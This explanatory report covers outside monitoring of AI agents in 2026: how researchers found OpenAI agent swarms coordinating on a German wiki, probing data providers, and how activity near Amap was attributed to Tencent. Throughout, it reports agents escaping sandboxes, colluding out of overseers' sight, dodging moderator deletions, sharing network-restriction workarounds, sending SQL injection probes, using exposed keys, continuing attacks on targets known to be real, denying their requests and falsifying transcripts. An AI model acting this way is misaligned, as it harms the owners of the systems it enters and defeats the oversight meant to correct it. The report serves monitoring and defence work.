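# Outside monitoring of frontier AI agents and the reporting of suspected intrusions

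## Who monitors AI agents from outside, and what counts as an unauthorised access attempt

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or program code. Where a chatbot would answer a question and stop, an agent may open dozens of pages, write a script, run it, read the error message and try another route. In 2026, agents that companies were still training or testing reached real computer systems they had no permission to enter. The best-known case is the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine-learning models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company's Claude models entered the systems of three other organisations. People outside the companies concerned discovered much of the year's activity or explained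 it afterwards. Their work, called outside monitoring, consists of finding traces of agents, inferring who ran them, investigating what happened and reporting it.

### Agents, sandboxes and transcripts

A model's developer is the company that trains it. Developers usually run an agent under training or test in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to limit what the agent can reach. Some sandboxes allow no internet connection. Others let the agent read web pages but not write to them. That seems to have been the rule for the OpenAI agents that left thousands of messages on a German programming wiki in May and June, according to collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, the report by the researchers who found them.

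Sandboxes also fail in different ways. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents escaped theirs by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. In Anthropic's three incidents, the model did not need to break out because the test machines were connected to the internet by mistake. The model had been told in its prompt that it had no internet access.

A transcript records the agent's actions in one run, their results and sometimes its chain of thought, which is the text a model writes before it acts or answers. A server receives only the agent's request, so the chain of thought is often the best evidence of why an agent did something, but developers normally keep it internal.

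Developers often run many agents in parallel. These agents are called a fleet if they do not communicate and a swarm if they communicate and work together. A fleet can become a swarm without anyone at the developer noticing. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes one such case. OpenAI meant its test agents to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

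### Training, evaluation, internal use and public deployment

An agent's behaviour can be evidence of different things depending on the setting in which it ran. In training, the developer sets the model tasks, scores its attempts and adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. Evaluations also use scored tasks, but only to measure what the model can do. In internal use, the developer's own staff put the model to work. In public deployment, customers use the model, normally with classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) in place.

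Tests of hacking ability often run with those filters off, to measure everything the model can do. *Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, describes an incident in one such test. AISI had also deliberately left internet access open. Anthropic's three incidents also happened without the usual filters, and the company says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour. These incidents therefore don't show how often a customer's agent would do the same.

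At the Black Hat security conference, Michael Dalton of OpenAI said that models like to cheat because training pushes them to work fast. According to Eastland's *OpenAI's models secretly joined forces months ahead of hacking Hugging Face*, he and a colleague also described tasks that were impossible as set, including one for which staff had forgotten to upload a file. Impossible tasks are a good way to find out how far an agent will go, though OpenAI seems to have set these by accident. Outside observers often have to guess the setting in which an agent is running. The wiki researchers, for example, could not tell whether the agents they had found were in training or being tested.

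Released agents also misbehave. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collected more than 183,000 transcripts that users had shared publicly and identified 698 incidents in which a deployed system acted against its user's intentions or concealed what it had done, according to ITWeb's *AI risk moves from what agents can see*. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over five months while general online discussion of the subject rose 1.7-fold, so growing attention alone probably does not explain the rise. But people tend to share transcripts that surprised them, so the count is a poor measure of how often ordinary runs go wrong.

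### Four positions from which outsiders observe

A public trace is a record of agent activity that anyone can read, such as a wiki's edit history or a public scan report. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) worked entirely from public traces in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*. Urlquery.net opens links that users submit and stores a report on each. In those reports, they found attempts to hack three public data providers. They saw no sign that any attempt had worked, but could not rule it out because the public records are incomplete and some scans are private. An advantage of using public traces is that other people can check the findings against the same data.

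The owner of a system that an agent contacts has its own server logs. Hugging Face noticed the July intrusion and suspected an AI agent before OpenAI said that its models were responsible, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* gives another owner's account. Agents probed the research institute's site and impersonated its staff in October, during someone else's evaluation. Logs only help an owner who checks them. Anthropic at first reached two of the three organisations affected in its own case, and neither had detected anything. Anthropic found those intrusions only by reviewing 141,006 past evaluation runs.

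Evaluators, which are outside organisations that test a developer's models, have the transcripts and network traffic from their own tests, but this access does not guarantee that anyone is watching. AISI discovered its incident through general security monitoring, when its security team saw unusual data leaving a research system up to three days after the behaviour began. It could then go through all 122 runs of the test to find the 10 in which agents had acted against real people or organisations. Anthropic's partner Irregular did not know that its test environment was connected to the internet.

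Outside investigators whom the developer lets in see the most. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises and received about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought. In exchange, they agreed that OpenAI could set the dates the inquiry covered and remove non-public information from the published text. METR states that, apart from removals noted in its report, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions. There was far too much material for three people to read, so METR also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

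| Position | What the observer sees | What the observer cannot see | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader of public traces | Posts, edits and scan reports that agents left on public sites | Chain of thought; private or deleted records; often the setting of the run | Cable and colleagues on urlquery.net |
| Owner of a contacted system | Requests that reached the system and what it sent back | The agent's task, its reasoning and usually the model | Hugging Face in July 2026, in the account by NPR |
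| Evaluator running a test | Transcripts and network traffic of its own runs | The developer's training runs and internal use | AISI and its cyber test |
| Investigator admitted by the developer | Internal transcripts, with raw chains of thought | Events outside the agreed scope; activity missing from the data supplied | METR at OpenAI |

### A scale from ordinary retrieval to copied data

An unauthorised access attempt is an action meant to reach data or functions that the system's owner has not opened to the agent, whether or not it succeeds. The owner here is the owner of the contacted system, whose permissions can differ from those of the agent's developer. An agent that escapes its sandbox to read a public statistics page has broken its developer's rule, but it has read only what the statistics office makes public. AISI's agents, by contrast, were allowed to use the internet but had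 no permission for what they did to other people's projects there.

Ordinary retrieval, which is a request for something open to everybody, is the lowest level on the scale and does not count as an unauthorised access attempt. Cable and colleagues found bursts of requests from November 2025 for theme-park statistics and Thai government data that may be only ordinary retrieval. They are also less sure that the same agents made these requests.

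Many sites allow human visitors but block programs, often with a captcha, a small puzzle meant to be hard for software. An agent that tries to get past one is seeking access to functions the owner has closed to it, even if any human visitor could open the same page. OpenAI's agents tried to solve captchas during the Hugging Face attack, in one instance with the help of another AI model, and it is unclear whether they succeeded, according to DT Next's *How OpenAI's Rogue AI Agents Tried to Trick a Robot Detector*.

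Using someone else's exposed credential goes a step further. In October a group called Swarmchasers reported that agents on infrastructure it linked to Tencent Cloud had sought information from Amap, Alibaba's map service. When Amap blocked their routine requests, the agents tried, among other things, access keys and security codes they had found in published program code. Anyone could read those keys, but Amap had not issued them to the agents. The Indian Express reports that most of the 2,818 recorded attempts failed or returned login screens, anti-bot pages or blanks, and that Swarmchasers found no breach of Amap's main anti-bot safeguards. Tencent acknowledged unintended browsing by agents it used to evaluate other companies' models, and said it had found no deliberate targeting.

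A vulnerability probe is input designed to make the target malfunction in a way that is useful to the sender. Cable and colleagues found that agents sent a small number of these probes to the University of New Mexico's digital library on 25 and 26 May. The probes included SQL injection, in which part of a request is worded so that a database will run it as a command. In *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) examined a similar attempt on a US Department of Education civil-rights database. In both cases, the researchers could confirm the attempt but not that it succeeded.

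It can be hard to tell whether an agent has successfully entered a system. Majid and colleagues also found that agents had reached staging systems, the copies of a website used to test changes, at Australia's national health statistics agency and elsewhere. Some requests returned data, all of it public as far as the investigators know. Whether that counts as entry depends on whether the owner meant the staging system to be open, which an outsider can only guess. The June breach of an Australian health portal is a clearer case. An OpenAI agent exploited an apparent weakness in the agency's systems, and CPO Magazine reports that the Australian government learned of the breach only in September. Cable and colleagues think that their finding about the health statistics agency probably overlaps with what the Australian prime minister announced. If it does, people with fuller information knew of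 a breach where the public records showed what looked like a failed probe. The step that public traces support is therefore best treated as a minimum.

At the top of the scale, the agent copies or alters data. In four runs of one Anthropic evaluation, Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials from a real company and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. The plainest example of alteration involves a released product. ITWeb reports that a Melbourne developer asked his personal agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class, and the agent did so by cancelling another person's booking. The booking software never checked whose reservation was being cancelled, so the agent had no access control to bypass. The scale measures how far an agent got into a system, not how skilled it was, and it is a poor guide to harm. In AISI's most serious sequence,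 for example, the agent primarily targeted a person's judgement, inventing identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code.

The word "hacking" is hard to place on this scale, as the German wiki case shows. The site lets the public edit it, so agents that posted messages there were using a function the owner had made available, regardless of what OpenAI had forbidden. That defence weakens once a moderator starts deleting the messages and the agents create backup pages to get around the deletions. The researchers also found efforts to tamper with the website itself. Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London called this a hacking attempt and that OpenAI disputed the description. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668* records the disagreement without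 settling it. A report on such a case is more useful if it describes the action and its result, which both sides can check, than if it argues over the label.

### Exceeding a task, and serving an attacker

Every case so far concerns an agent that went beyond what its operator wanted. Human attackers also use agents, and in those cases the operator intends the harm. The security company Deepwatch describes an espionage campaign, which it labels Chinese state-sponsored, with 13 synchronised servers in Hong Kong and implants built to steal credentials. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* leaves attacks planned by a human off its list of the year's incidents and calls them much more common. An attacker has to be identified and stopped, while a developer whose agent overran its task can usually be reached by phone.

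Hacking tests fall between the two. Anthropic told Claude to break into a fictional target, and Claude broke into real companies instead. Anthropic regards this as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the model had false information about where it was. That is reasonable for most of the runs, but less so for those in which the model recognised that the target was real and carried on.

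An affected organisation could hardly have told those runs apart, because its logs would show only hostile requests that ended at some point. Opus 4.7 continued after writing in its reasoning that the system was real. Mythos 5 noted that publishing a malicious software package would be a real attack if the internet were real, but its reasoning then returned to the conclusion that everything was simulated, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. An unnamed research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

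Someone reading a log can also infer a motive that was never there. Two of xAI's Grok Bot agents made 31 attempts in five days to open company email, calendars and other accounts at the security firm NewCore. Some of the attempts came after an employee had turned down the bot's offers of recurring work four times in an afternoon. xAI traced the requests to a built-in background check-in feature, according to Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data*, although the pattern looks like defiance. The bot had denied making any requests when an employee asked, so its own account did not help explain them.

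Even a full transcript may not show what an agent understood or did. AISI had the transcripts of its runs but could not tell when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. METR found that agents had falsified roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated on a small scale, by making it look as if they had run a different command.

### Earlier proposals and the events of 2026

Well before this, *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) had proposed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. The AI Incident Database had been collecting reports of harm from AI systems since 2020. Both focused mainly on deployed systems, where a user or bystander could notice that something had gone wrong. Many of the 2026 agents had no user, and some of the organisations they entered did not know there was anything to report.

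Automated records of the new cases have been unreliable. The OECD's public incident monitor, which uses AI-generated summaries, has at least two entries on the German wiki incident. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start of the activity to May 2023, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to spring 2024. The activity actually began in May 2026. Anyone counting incidents from such a database would count this one twice and in the wrong years.

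There are also too many cases for investigators to examine quickly. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic could be investigating tens of thousands of breaches involving their agents. An OpenAI spokesperson expected that checking cases and notifying third parties would take months. Outsiders working from public data can be faster. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how, within a few hours of the first report on the wiki, the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller had given the published data to his own AI agent and was sharing more sites where agents had posted.

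## Searching public records for traces of agents

A search of public records starts with a guess about where agents could have left text or requests. The researcher then goes through those records, separates the agents' activity from that of people and ordinary bots, rebuilds deleted material, removes personal data and releases the dataset so that others can check it. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen took all these steps for their report on the German wiki, published on 4 September. Later that month, teams at the research lab Transluce and the security company Asymmetric Security searched other kinds of records and found attempts to hack into public data providers.

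### Guessing where agents could write

After the Hugging Face attack, Von Arx and her colleagues searched the internet for traces of other agents, with no particular site in mind. They tried several methods. The one that worked started from the idea that a developer might allow agents to read the web but not post to it. Some old websites have quirks that let such an agent leave text anyway, so the researchers asked the language model Kimi K3 which kinds of software might have them. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) quotes the researchers' appendix describing the exchange. Kimi's list included forums, bulletin boards and early wikis. When they asked for particular programs, UseModWiki came second among the wikis. The German site appears to run on UseModWiki or one of its offshoots.

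Asking a language model makes sense because the agents are language models too. Willison wondered how so many of them had arrived at the same neglected site, and suggested that they might have learned its location in training. A reader discussing the collusion.wiki report on the forum LessWrong argued instead that individual agents had searched for sites they could write to, and that DSEWiki, the part of the German site they used most, came up early. The dates fit this explanation better, since agents tried to edit a different wiki on 11 May, 13 days before they first managed to write to DSEWiki. If they were searching, another model trained on much of the same text would tend to produce the same candidates, which may be why Kimi's list was so useful. The method takes little effort and anyone can repeat it, but it will miss places that a model doesn't list early.

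### What the agents left on the German wiki

DSEWiki is 25 years old, and people had edited it only 20 times in the past decade. On 24 May agents began posting lists of links useful for their tasks. According to Willison, a moderator noticed on 2 June and cleaned up what looked like spam. Activity jumped on 16 June, when the agents began writing to one another directly, and they made about 13,000 edits over the next seven days. On 20 June one agent posted a way around OpenAI's network restrictions, and 14 minutes later another claimed it had worked. The agents stopped abruptly on 22 June, after editing on 26 of the previous 30 days. The only later edits in collusion.wiki's timeline are from 1 and 2 July, and Willison says they concern a different topic.

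The posts also show that the agents had to look up statistics on the web, usually in a series of five questions. In one example, an agent had 15 minutes and 44 seconds for the first question, then a break of 43 and a half minutes in which it could search and experiment without knowing what would come next. Later questions could have time limits as short as 65 seconds. Von Arx and her colleagues guess that the designers wanted agents to use the break to gather material they might need.

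Many agents received questions that others had already answered, and they could copy an answer from the wiki faster than they could find one. Agents also tried to learn upcoming questions early so that they had more time to answer them. Some stored compressed parts of a US college dataset across several wiki pages. Public traces rarely give this much information about a motive. The researchers could not read the agents' chain of thought, but the agents had written down their questions, deadlines and requests for help.

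NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, a Reuters story under another headline, gives more than 15,000 edits, while the researchers give about 18,000 posts. The figures differ mainly because Reuters counts edits on DSEWiki and the researchers count posts on several sites. For DSEWiki alone, collusion.wiki gives about 17,000 agent edits, which is consistent with "more than 15,000". Reuters also saw the report before publication, so its figure may come from an earlier count.

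According to Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet*, the agents created roughly 400 pages a day at the peak. The number of edits was higher, at nearly 1,900 a day in the busiest week, because the agents edited many pages more than once. Figures for other incidents may count edits, posts or pages, and may cover different sites, so they need checking before any comparison.

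### Telling agents from people and ordinary bots

The agents' posts were fairly easy to separate from human ones on DSEWiki because hardly anyone else used the site. The researchers told Reuters they recognised the agents by their superhuman speed and their intense focus on technical questions of the kind AI companies use in tests. The agents also referred to themselves and each other as agents. They used more than 3,700 names, about half of which suggested a connection with OpenAI.

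The agents' reactions to the moderator are better evidence than their speed, which alone would not distinguish them from spam bots. On 19 June, one agent noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and made a backup page with a name beginning with ZZZ so that the page would last longer. A simple script can repost a deleted page, but it would not normally work out the order of deletions and choose a name to suit. Agents also replaced the wiki's front page with their own collection of links nine times, and the moderator restored it each time.

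The names are useful for finding agent activity, but they don't reliably show when it happened. The researchers believe that each agent was told a different, randomly assigned date, so a name like "OAIResearchMar26" may not mean the agent was active in March. The wiki's own timestamps should be used for dating instead. Because anyone can type such a name, the researchers also relied on network addresses when they linked the activity to OpenAI.

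Agents' scans are harder to identify on urlquery.net because people use the site every day to check suspicious links. Cable and colleagues, whose study Transluce published on 23 September, describe about 30,000 scans as potentially from agents. They rate the evidence in their timeline as higher or moderate confidence, and they place the bursts of requests from November 2025 in the moderate group. A person with a simple script could also have sent those requests.

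The evidence is stronger from 6 March, when something tried to retrieve Thai drug-enforcement statistics and switched to a more elaborate method each time the previous one failed. From mid-April, the last of these methods appears in thousands of requests, many of them for the same data sources that the wiki agents wanted. This traffic collapsed on the same day as the activity on the wiki. Two unrelated groups of users would be unlikely to stop on the same day, even if both were interested in public statistics. The timing is good evidence of a link for the spring and early summer, but much weaker evidence of one for the scans from November.

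Traces left since 4 September are harder to interpret because the agents' names and phrases are now public. Pranksters can imitate them, and researchers have sent out their own AI agents to look for more. A trace that predates the wiki report is therefore stronger evidence than a later one. The most recent activity that Cable and colleagues describe, from 16 September, probably needs more corroboration than the scans from May and June.

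### Rebuilding deleted material

At the peak, DSEWiki's moderator was deleting about 100 pages a day. The deletions hid the pages from ordinary visitors, but the wiki kept their edit history, which the researchers used to reconstruct the text. Recovery depended on each site's settings. DSEWiki saves every edit of more than 64 characters, while Fractal, another affected wiki, saves those of more than 100. A few deleted pages are permanently lost. Short messages are the most likely to be missing, which matters for studying how the agents talked to each other.

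Copies can also survive on sites that the people deleting them overlooked. After the July attack, OpenAI and Hugging Face tried to remove some of the attack material from public view. *Public evidence of the OpenAI HuggingFace AI attack* reports that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found a copy anyway, probably one of many duplicates. The code was no longer dangerous. The paper criticizes the clean-up because it would probably deter a human searcher but not a machine, and says the companies could have had an AI check their work.

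*Further public evidence of the OpenAI HuggingFace attack* describes another accidental copy, made when a public repository called hub-stats automatically captured some of the malicious code the agents used. The investigators extracted from this copy the program the agents used to send commands to the compromised system. They warn that their conclusions about the agents' psychology and motives, and about who ran them, are more subjective than the rest.

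Repeated sweeps of the internet could make investigators less dependent on this kind of luck. A reader in the LessWrong discussion proposed them as a way to record evidence before agents or site administrators remove it, and to catch new incidents as they happen. An administrator who finds thousands of junk pages will naturally want to delete them, and has no reason to suspect that they are evidence. DSEWiki's moderator began deleting pages in early June, but the researchers didn't find the site until late August.

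### Redacting and releasing the data

Von Arx and her colleagues host their own copy of the agents' pages. They tried to remove all personally identifiable information from it, and they left out legitimate human activity except for moderators' deletions of agent posts. This protects the wiki's users but makes the copy less useful for checking whether the researchers correctly distinguished people from agents. A sceptic would have to visit the original wiki, which publicly logs every visitor's IP address.

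Besides names and email addresses, researchers need to remove access keys from logs before publishing them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites*, reports that agents requested a single Vanderbilt University news link tens of thousands of times. The university's public statistics page recorded their queries for FBI crime data, along with one user's access key. Publishing that log unchanged would expose the key again.

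The posts also contain advice on getting around restrictions, which a future agent could read. A reader in the LessWrong discussion said that the collusion.wiki site rejects requests from Anthropic's and OpenAI's servers. The reader could see why but disliked the precedent, and did not think it wise to stop language models from learning about efforts to document their misbehaviour. Such a block also hinders researchers who want to use those companies' models to analyse the data. It would not stop a determined agent, because other people have since copied the dataset. Within hours of the report, Willison had turned the dataset into a 68-megabyte database that anyone could search in a browser.

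### Following the traces to other sites

Releasing the data let other people look for the same agents elsewhere. Wiedermann-Möller told his own AI agent to search for traces of them, such as the odd names they gave themselves and the phrases they reused. Swarmchasers, the volunteer group he belongs to, soon claimed to have found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites. Axios cautions that most of these finds consist of only a handful of posts, that nobody has independently confirmed many of them, and that the volunteers could not trace most of the new sites to any company.

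CNA's *Exclusive-OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, another Reuters story, compares the findings of six sets of investigators. Many looked for strings of text that also appeared on the German wiki at about the same time. Others matched usernames or searched for the obscure demographic questions the agents had to answer, such as one about cancer prevalence in Iowa. These questions make good search terms because few people would ask them, especially on a wiki about text-editing software.

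Kenneth Russell DeGraff, a software developer and former congressional aide, found traces of agents on at least 10 sites. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18 previously undisclosed sites, and Von Arx's group counted 23. These figures can't be added together because most of the investigators found the same core set of wikis, text-storage sites and university link shorteners. Reuters could not verify every claim, but everyone it spoke to put the number above 10.

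Most of the finds are small. Agents made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts high school teacher had set up in 2008, and left links there to help each other with tasks. On simple text-sharing sites, they exchanged more than 100 messages about the Iowa cancer question. DeGraff also found that agents had searched the web for exposed API keys (codes that let a program use an online service) and used them to get data from the FBI's crime-statistics site. One key came from an obscure page on the code-sharing site GitHub. The keys got the agents past restrictions meant for bots, but the statistics were public, and the researchers stress that the agents did not hack a private FBI database.

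Fingerprints can only identify agents that resemble the ones already known. These searches would miss a swarm that used different names and worked on different questions. Someone would have to guess its location from scratch, as Von Arx and her colleagues did with the first swarm.

### Hacking attempts in urlquery's scan reports

Agents first probed the University of New Mexico's digital library, one of three data providers in Cable and colleagues' study. They probed Data USA, a provider of public statistics, on 28 May and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 20 and 21 June. The New Mexico attempts included SQL injection and path traversal, which means requesting files outside the folders that a website is meant to share. Each provider received only a few probes, and the scans contain no sign that any succeeded.

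None of the tasks was related to hacking. The agents appear to have been looking up data for web-search questions, and they tried exploits after ordinary methods had failed. A developer that monitors only its hacking tests would miss behaviour like this. The wiki posts had already shown that agents were interested in these sites, but the researchers needed a second kind of record to find out what the agents had sent to them. The researchers link the Data USA and Australian attempts to the wiki agents because the targets, tactics and timing match. They do not make the same direct link for the New Mexico attempt.

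Cable and colleagues also think the change over time is consistent with agents learning the behaviour over one or more training runs, though they say it does not prove this. In November the agents may have used urlquery.net only to look things up. By March they were finding creative ways around access limits, and by May they were trying exploits. The evidence for such a progression is thin because it depends on the November requests coming from earlier versions of the same agents, which the researchers are least sure of. The same sequence could also appear if a developer had switched to a more capable model or set harder questions in the spring.

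Their timeline also includes what Transluce calls the RubyGems hack, which it dates from 5 May to 18 June. RubyGems is a public registry of software packages for the Ruby programming language. The incident began 19 days before the first successful edit on DSEWiki and ended four days before the agents there stopped. It is the earliest previously reported incident on the timeline, which is why Transluce says the March activity came about two months before anything already known. The overlap in dates does not show that the same agents were responsible. Several groups of agents could have been active that spring, and the researchers who reported the wiki activity believe that the agents they found were distinct from those that attacked Hugging Face.

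### A 48-hour search by Asymmetric Security

Majid and colleagues investigated the same activity over the last weekend of September, using only public data, and published their results on 1 October. They combined the wiki posts and urlquery scans with pages preserved by Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive. They found evidence that agents had probed a wider set of websites, including those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the International Energy Agency and the Mayo Clinic.

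Some of the archived requests resemble the reconnaissance an attacker does before breaking in. On 19 June, Climate Reanalyzer, a climate-data site, received requests for configuration files and for a backup copy of a program that runs on its server. Site owners sometimes expose such files by accident, and the files can contain information not meant for the public. Majid and colleagues found no evidence that these requests succeeded. The attempt on the US Department of Education's database, which Transluce had reported first, was made two days earlier.

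The investigators' strongest finding is that agents accessed staging systems. At the Australian institute, agents reached what the investigators understand to be the pre-production system and ran a small program that selected rows from a workbook of prescription data, calculated averages and sent back the results. The workbook was public, so the agents seem to have been doing their assigned research, but on a system they were probably not supposed to access. The investigators saw similar activity on staging systems belonging to Data USA, the health-statistics institute IHME and the UN's trade and development body. The archived request to the UN system dates from 23 April, a month before agents first wrote to DSEWiki.

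The records are easier to interpret together. On 21 June an agent calling itself ResearchHelperY posted on the German wiki, asking for exact Australian prescription figures for local areas in Victoria and for ways to retrieve them. The moderator later deleted the post. Urlquery.net recorded the hacking attempts against the Australian institute on 20 and 21 June. Alongside the wiki post, those attempts look more like agents stuck on a statistics question than an attack on a government health agency, which the scans alone might suggest. The institute would have had to deal with the same hostile requests in either case.

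The probes of the Education Department, Climate Reanalyzer and the Australian institute all happened during the wiki's busiest week. The agents may have been most aggressive then, or investigators may simply have looked hardest at that week.

Some of the agents' methods left records that were later erased or that outsiders cannot open. The agents also tried to create accounts with disposable email services, browser platforms and scanning services, and activity inside such accounts may never appear in public records. Majid and colleagues therefore conclude that public information cannot rule out access to sensitive data. Two days of searching extended the list of targets considerably, but more time with the same records would not show whether the agents accessed sensitive data, though the owners' server logs might.

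### Transcripts that users post

Searches of this kind mostly find agents that have no user. For released products, researchers can also collect the transcripts that people post online, as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience did. They will find a transcript only if a user noticed something and posted it where the researchers look. Searches of public records can also find wiki posts that nobody noticed at the time, as long as the site kept them and somebody later thinks of searching there.

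User-posted transcripts usually include the user's instructions, which is a large advantage because a researcher can compare what the person asked for with what the agent did. Von Arx and her colleagues had to work out the task from the agents' posts. But a user can trim or edit a transcript before posting it, while a wiki's edit history records times and changes that the person or agent posting did not choose.

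The Centre's 698 incidents come from many users and many separate conversations, so they give some idea of the variety of things that go wrong in released products. The 18,000 wiki posts appear to come from one swarm working on one type of task, and they describe a single episode in far more detail. Because the two figures count different things, comparing them can't show whether agents misbehave more in training or testing than in ordinary use. Both methods would also miss an agent that oversteps inside a company's private systems, unless an employee notices and posts about it.

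## Attributing activity to a company or a model

Attribution means inferring from traces of activity whether an AI agent was responsible, whose infrastructure it used, which organisation ran it, and which model powered it. Finding a trace of an agent does not by itself reveal who ran it.

The company running an agent may not be the one that developed its model. The Swarmchasers suspected that Tencent's own models powered the agents that queried Amap, Alibaba's map service, but Tencent said it had been evaluating other companies' models.

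### Evidence for each question

| Question | Evidence that helps | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Was it an AI agent? | New code for each attempt; a change of method after each failure | A person can use scripts or imitate a known agent |
| Whose infrastructure? | Network addresses; names of proxies (servers that forward traffic) | Agents can send requests through other people's services |
| Which organisation ran it? | Names of private systems; visits by company staff; the company's confirmation | Anyone can rent cloud servers, and customers also run a company's models |
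| Which model? | Code style; the name a model gives itself; the company's own records | Models sometimes give the wrong name, and instructions can supply one |

Network addresses are often the easiest evidence to get. A site owner can use public registries to look up which organisation holds the address a request came from. But the lookup identifies only the last machine to handle the request. When an agent opens a page through urlquery.net, the page's owner sees urlquery.net's address. The agents that queried Amap also tried to go through Baidu's translation tool, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agent fleet likely from Chinese firm Tencent pulled data*. The agents on the German wiki sometimes used Tor, an anonymity network, and servers from Amazon and DigitalOcean, according to collusion.wiki. An owner who relied on those addresses might have suspected the wrong company.

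Shared targets, tactics and timing can link two sets of traces to the same agents. If researchers know who produced one set, they can attribute the other. This attribution is weaker when many unrelated agents could have left similar traces.

### The agents that queried Amap

The Swarmchasers published a preliminary report on 4 October, while the agents were still running. Alecto Irene Perez and Ethan Elasky lead the group, according to Infobae's *Una flota de agentes de IA vinculada a Tencent recorrió los mapas* (2026). Each run was an attempt to find out what share of Amap's users arrived at each entrance of one place, such as a park, museum or hospital. For Chengdu Zoo, one agent obtained figures of 71% for the north gate, 23% for the east gate and 6% for the southeast gate.

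The code is good evidence that these were AI agents. Infobae reports 428 different programs. A person collecting this data would normally write one script and reuse it for every location, whereas an agent that starts each run afresh has to write a new one each time. The agents also used more than 1,100 variations of the request to avoid getting stored copies of pages, but this is weaker evidence because a simple script can add a random number to each request. Most of the remaining doubt disappeared on 7 October, when some of the agents began replying to the researchers' messages.

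The number of agents is less clear. Tom's Hardware reports that four to eight runs were active at once on the busiest day, with a peak of 14, while Infobae puts the peak at 15. The researchers acknowledged that a handful of fast agents could have produced the same pattern.

To identify the infrastructure, the researchers looked at where the agents sent their results. The agents' programs used inboxes on webhook.site, a service that receives data from other programs and discloses the network address of each inbox's creator. The researchers could read 16 inboxes connected with Amap. Fifteen came from Tencent Cloud, 13 of them created by a script. The other came from Iraq and was apparently created by a person.

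Nine requests also reached the inboxes directly from Tencent Cloud in Hong Kong. Someone who had seen an inbox's address in a public scan could in principle have rented a server there and sent false requests, but that can't explain a request about Ta'er Temple. It arrived one second after the inbox was created and 35 seconds before the address appeared anywhere public, when only the environment that created the inbox could have had the address.

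Tencent Cloud rents servers to anyone, so the addresses could not show that Tencent was running the agents. The name of the proxy that forwarded the nine requests, "hysandbox-ats", was a better clue. HY is Tencent's abbreviation for Hunyuan, its family of AI models, and ATS matches Apache Traffic Server, the proxy's software. But whoever runs a proxy chooses its name, so the researchers treated the name as self-reported.

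The Swarmchasers found some support for attributing the activity to Tencent. Tencent holds a security certificate for addresses under hysandbox.tencent-cloud.com, so the matching name is unlikely to be a coincidence. An impostor is harder to rule out, because certificate records are generally public and someone could have copied the name from them. The addresses also lead to Tencent's network in Beijing, and nothing connects them directly to the proxy in Hong Kong. Another team's tests, which the Swarmchasers had not reviewed, suggested that the agents were not using the standard mode of Tencent Cloud's public sandbox service. This makes it slightly less likely that an ordinary customer was responsible, though a customer could have rented plain servers instead.

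Unrelated agents can evidently arrive at the same workaround. The agents used urlquery.net to get around restrictions, as OpenAI's agents had done, which could have suggested that they too came from OpenAI. The timing could also have suggested this, since their first scan came three days after OpenAI announced a pause in training and testing its most capable models, but the Swarmchasers found no connection between the two events.

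The researchers first guessed that the model was Hunyuan, because the proxy's name suggested it and the code's style was closer to Hunyuan and to GLM, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, than to Anthropic's Claude. One classifier gave Claude a 0% reading, and a second ranked Tencent's Hy4 first. This evidence is indirect, since a classifier can only rank the models its makers included. Exame's *Agentes de IA tentam driblar proteções do 'Google Maps' chinês* (2026) notes that no record identified the model or showed that the agents were in training.

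### Tencent's reply

The Swarmchasers published their full report on 14 October, and Tencent replied two days later, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国AI代理被指首现“失控”行为 官方提守牢AI安全底线*. In a post on X, the company's Hunyuan unit said the activity came from evaluations of third-party models, not from Hunyuan models. The Indian Express' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* describes the agents as "used to evaluate third-party models", which leaves unclear whether the agents ran on those models or were testing them. Lianhe Zaobao takes the statement to mean that third-party models did the browsing. Sources close to Tencent told the researchers the same, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Agents Told Researchers They Were Claude. They Likely Weren't*.

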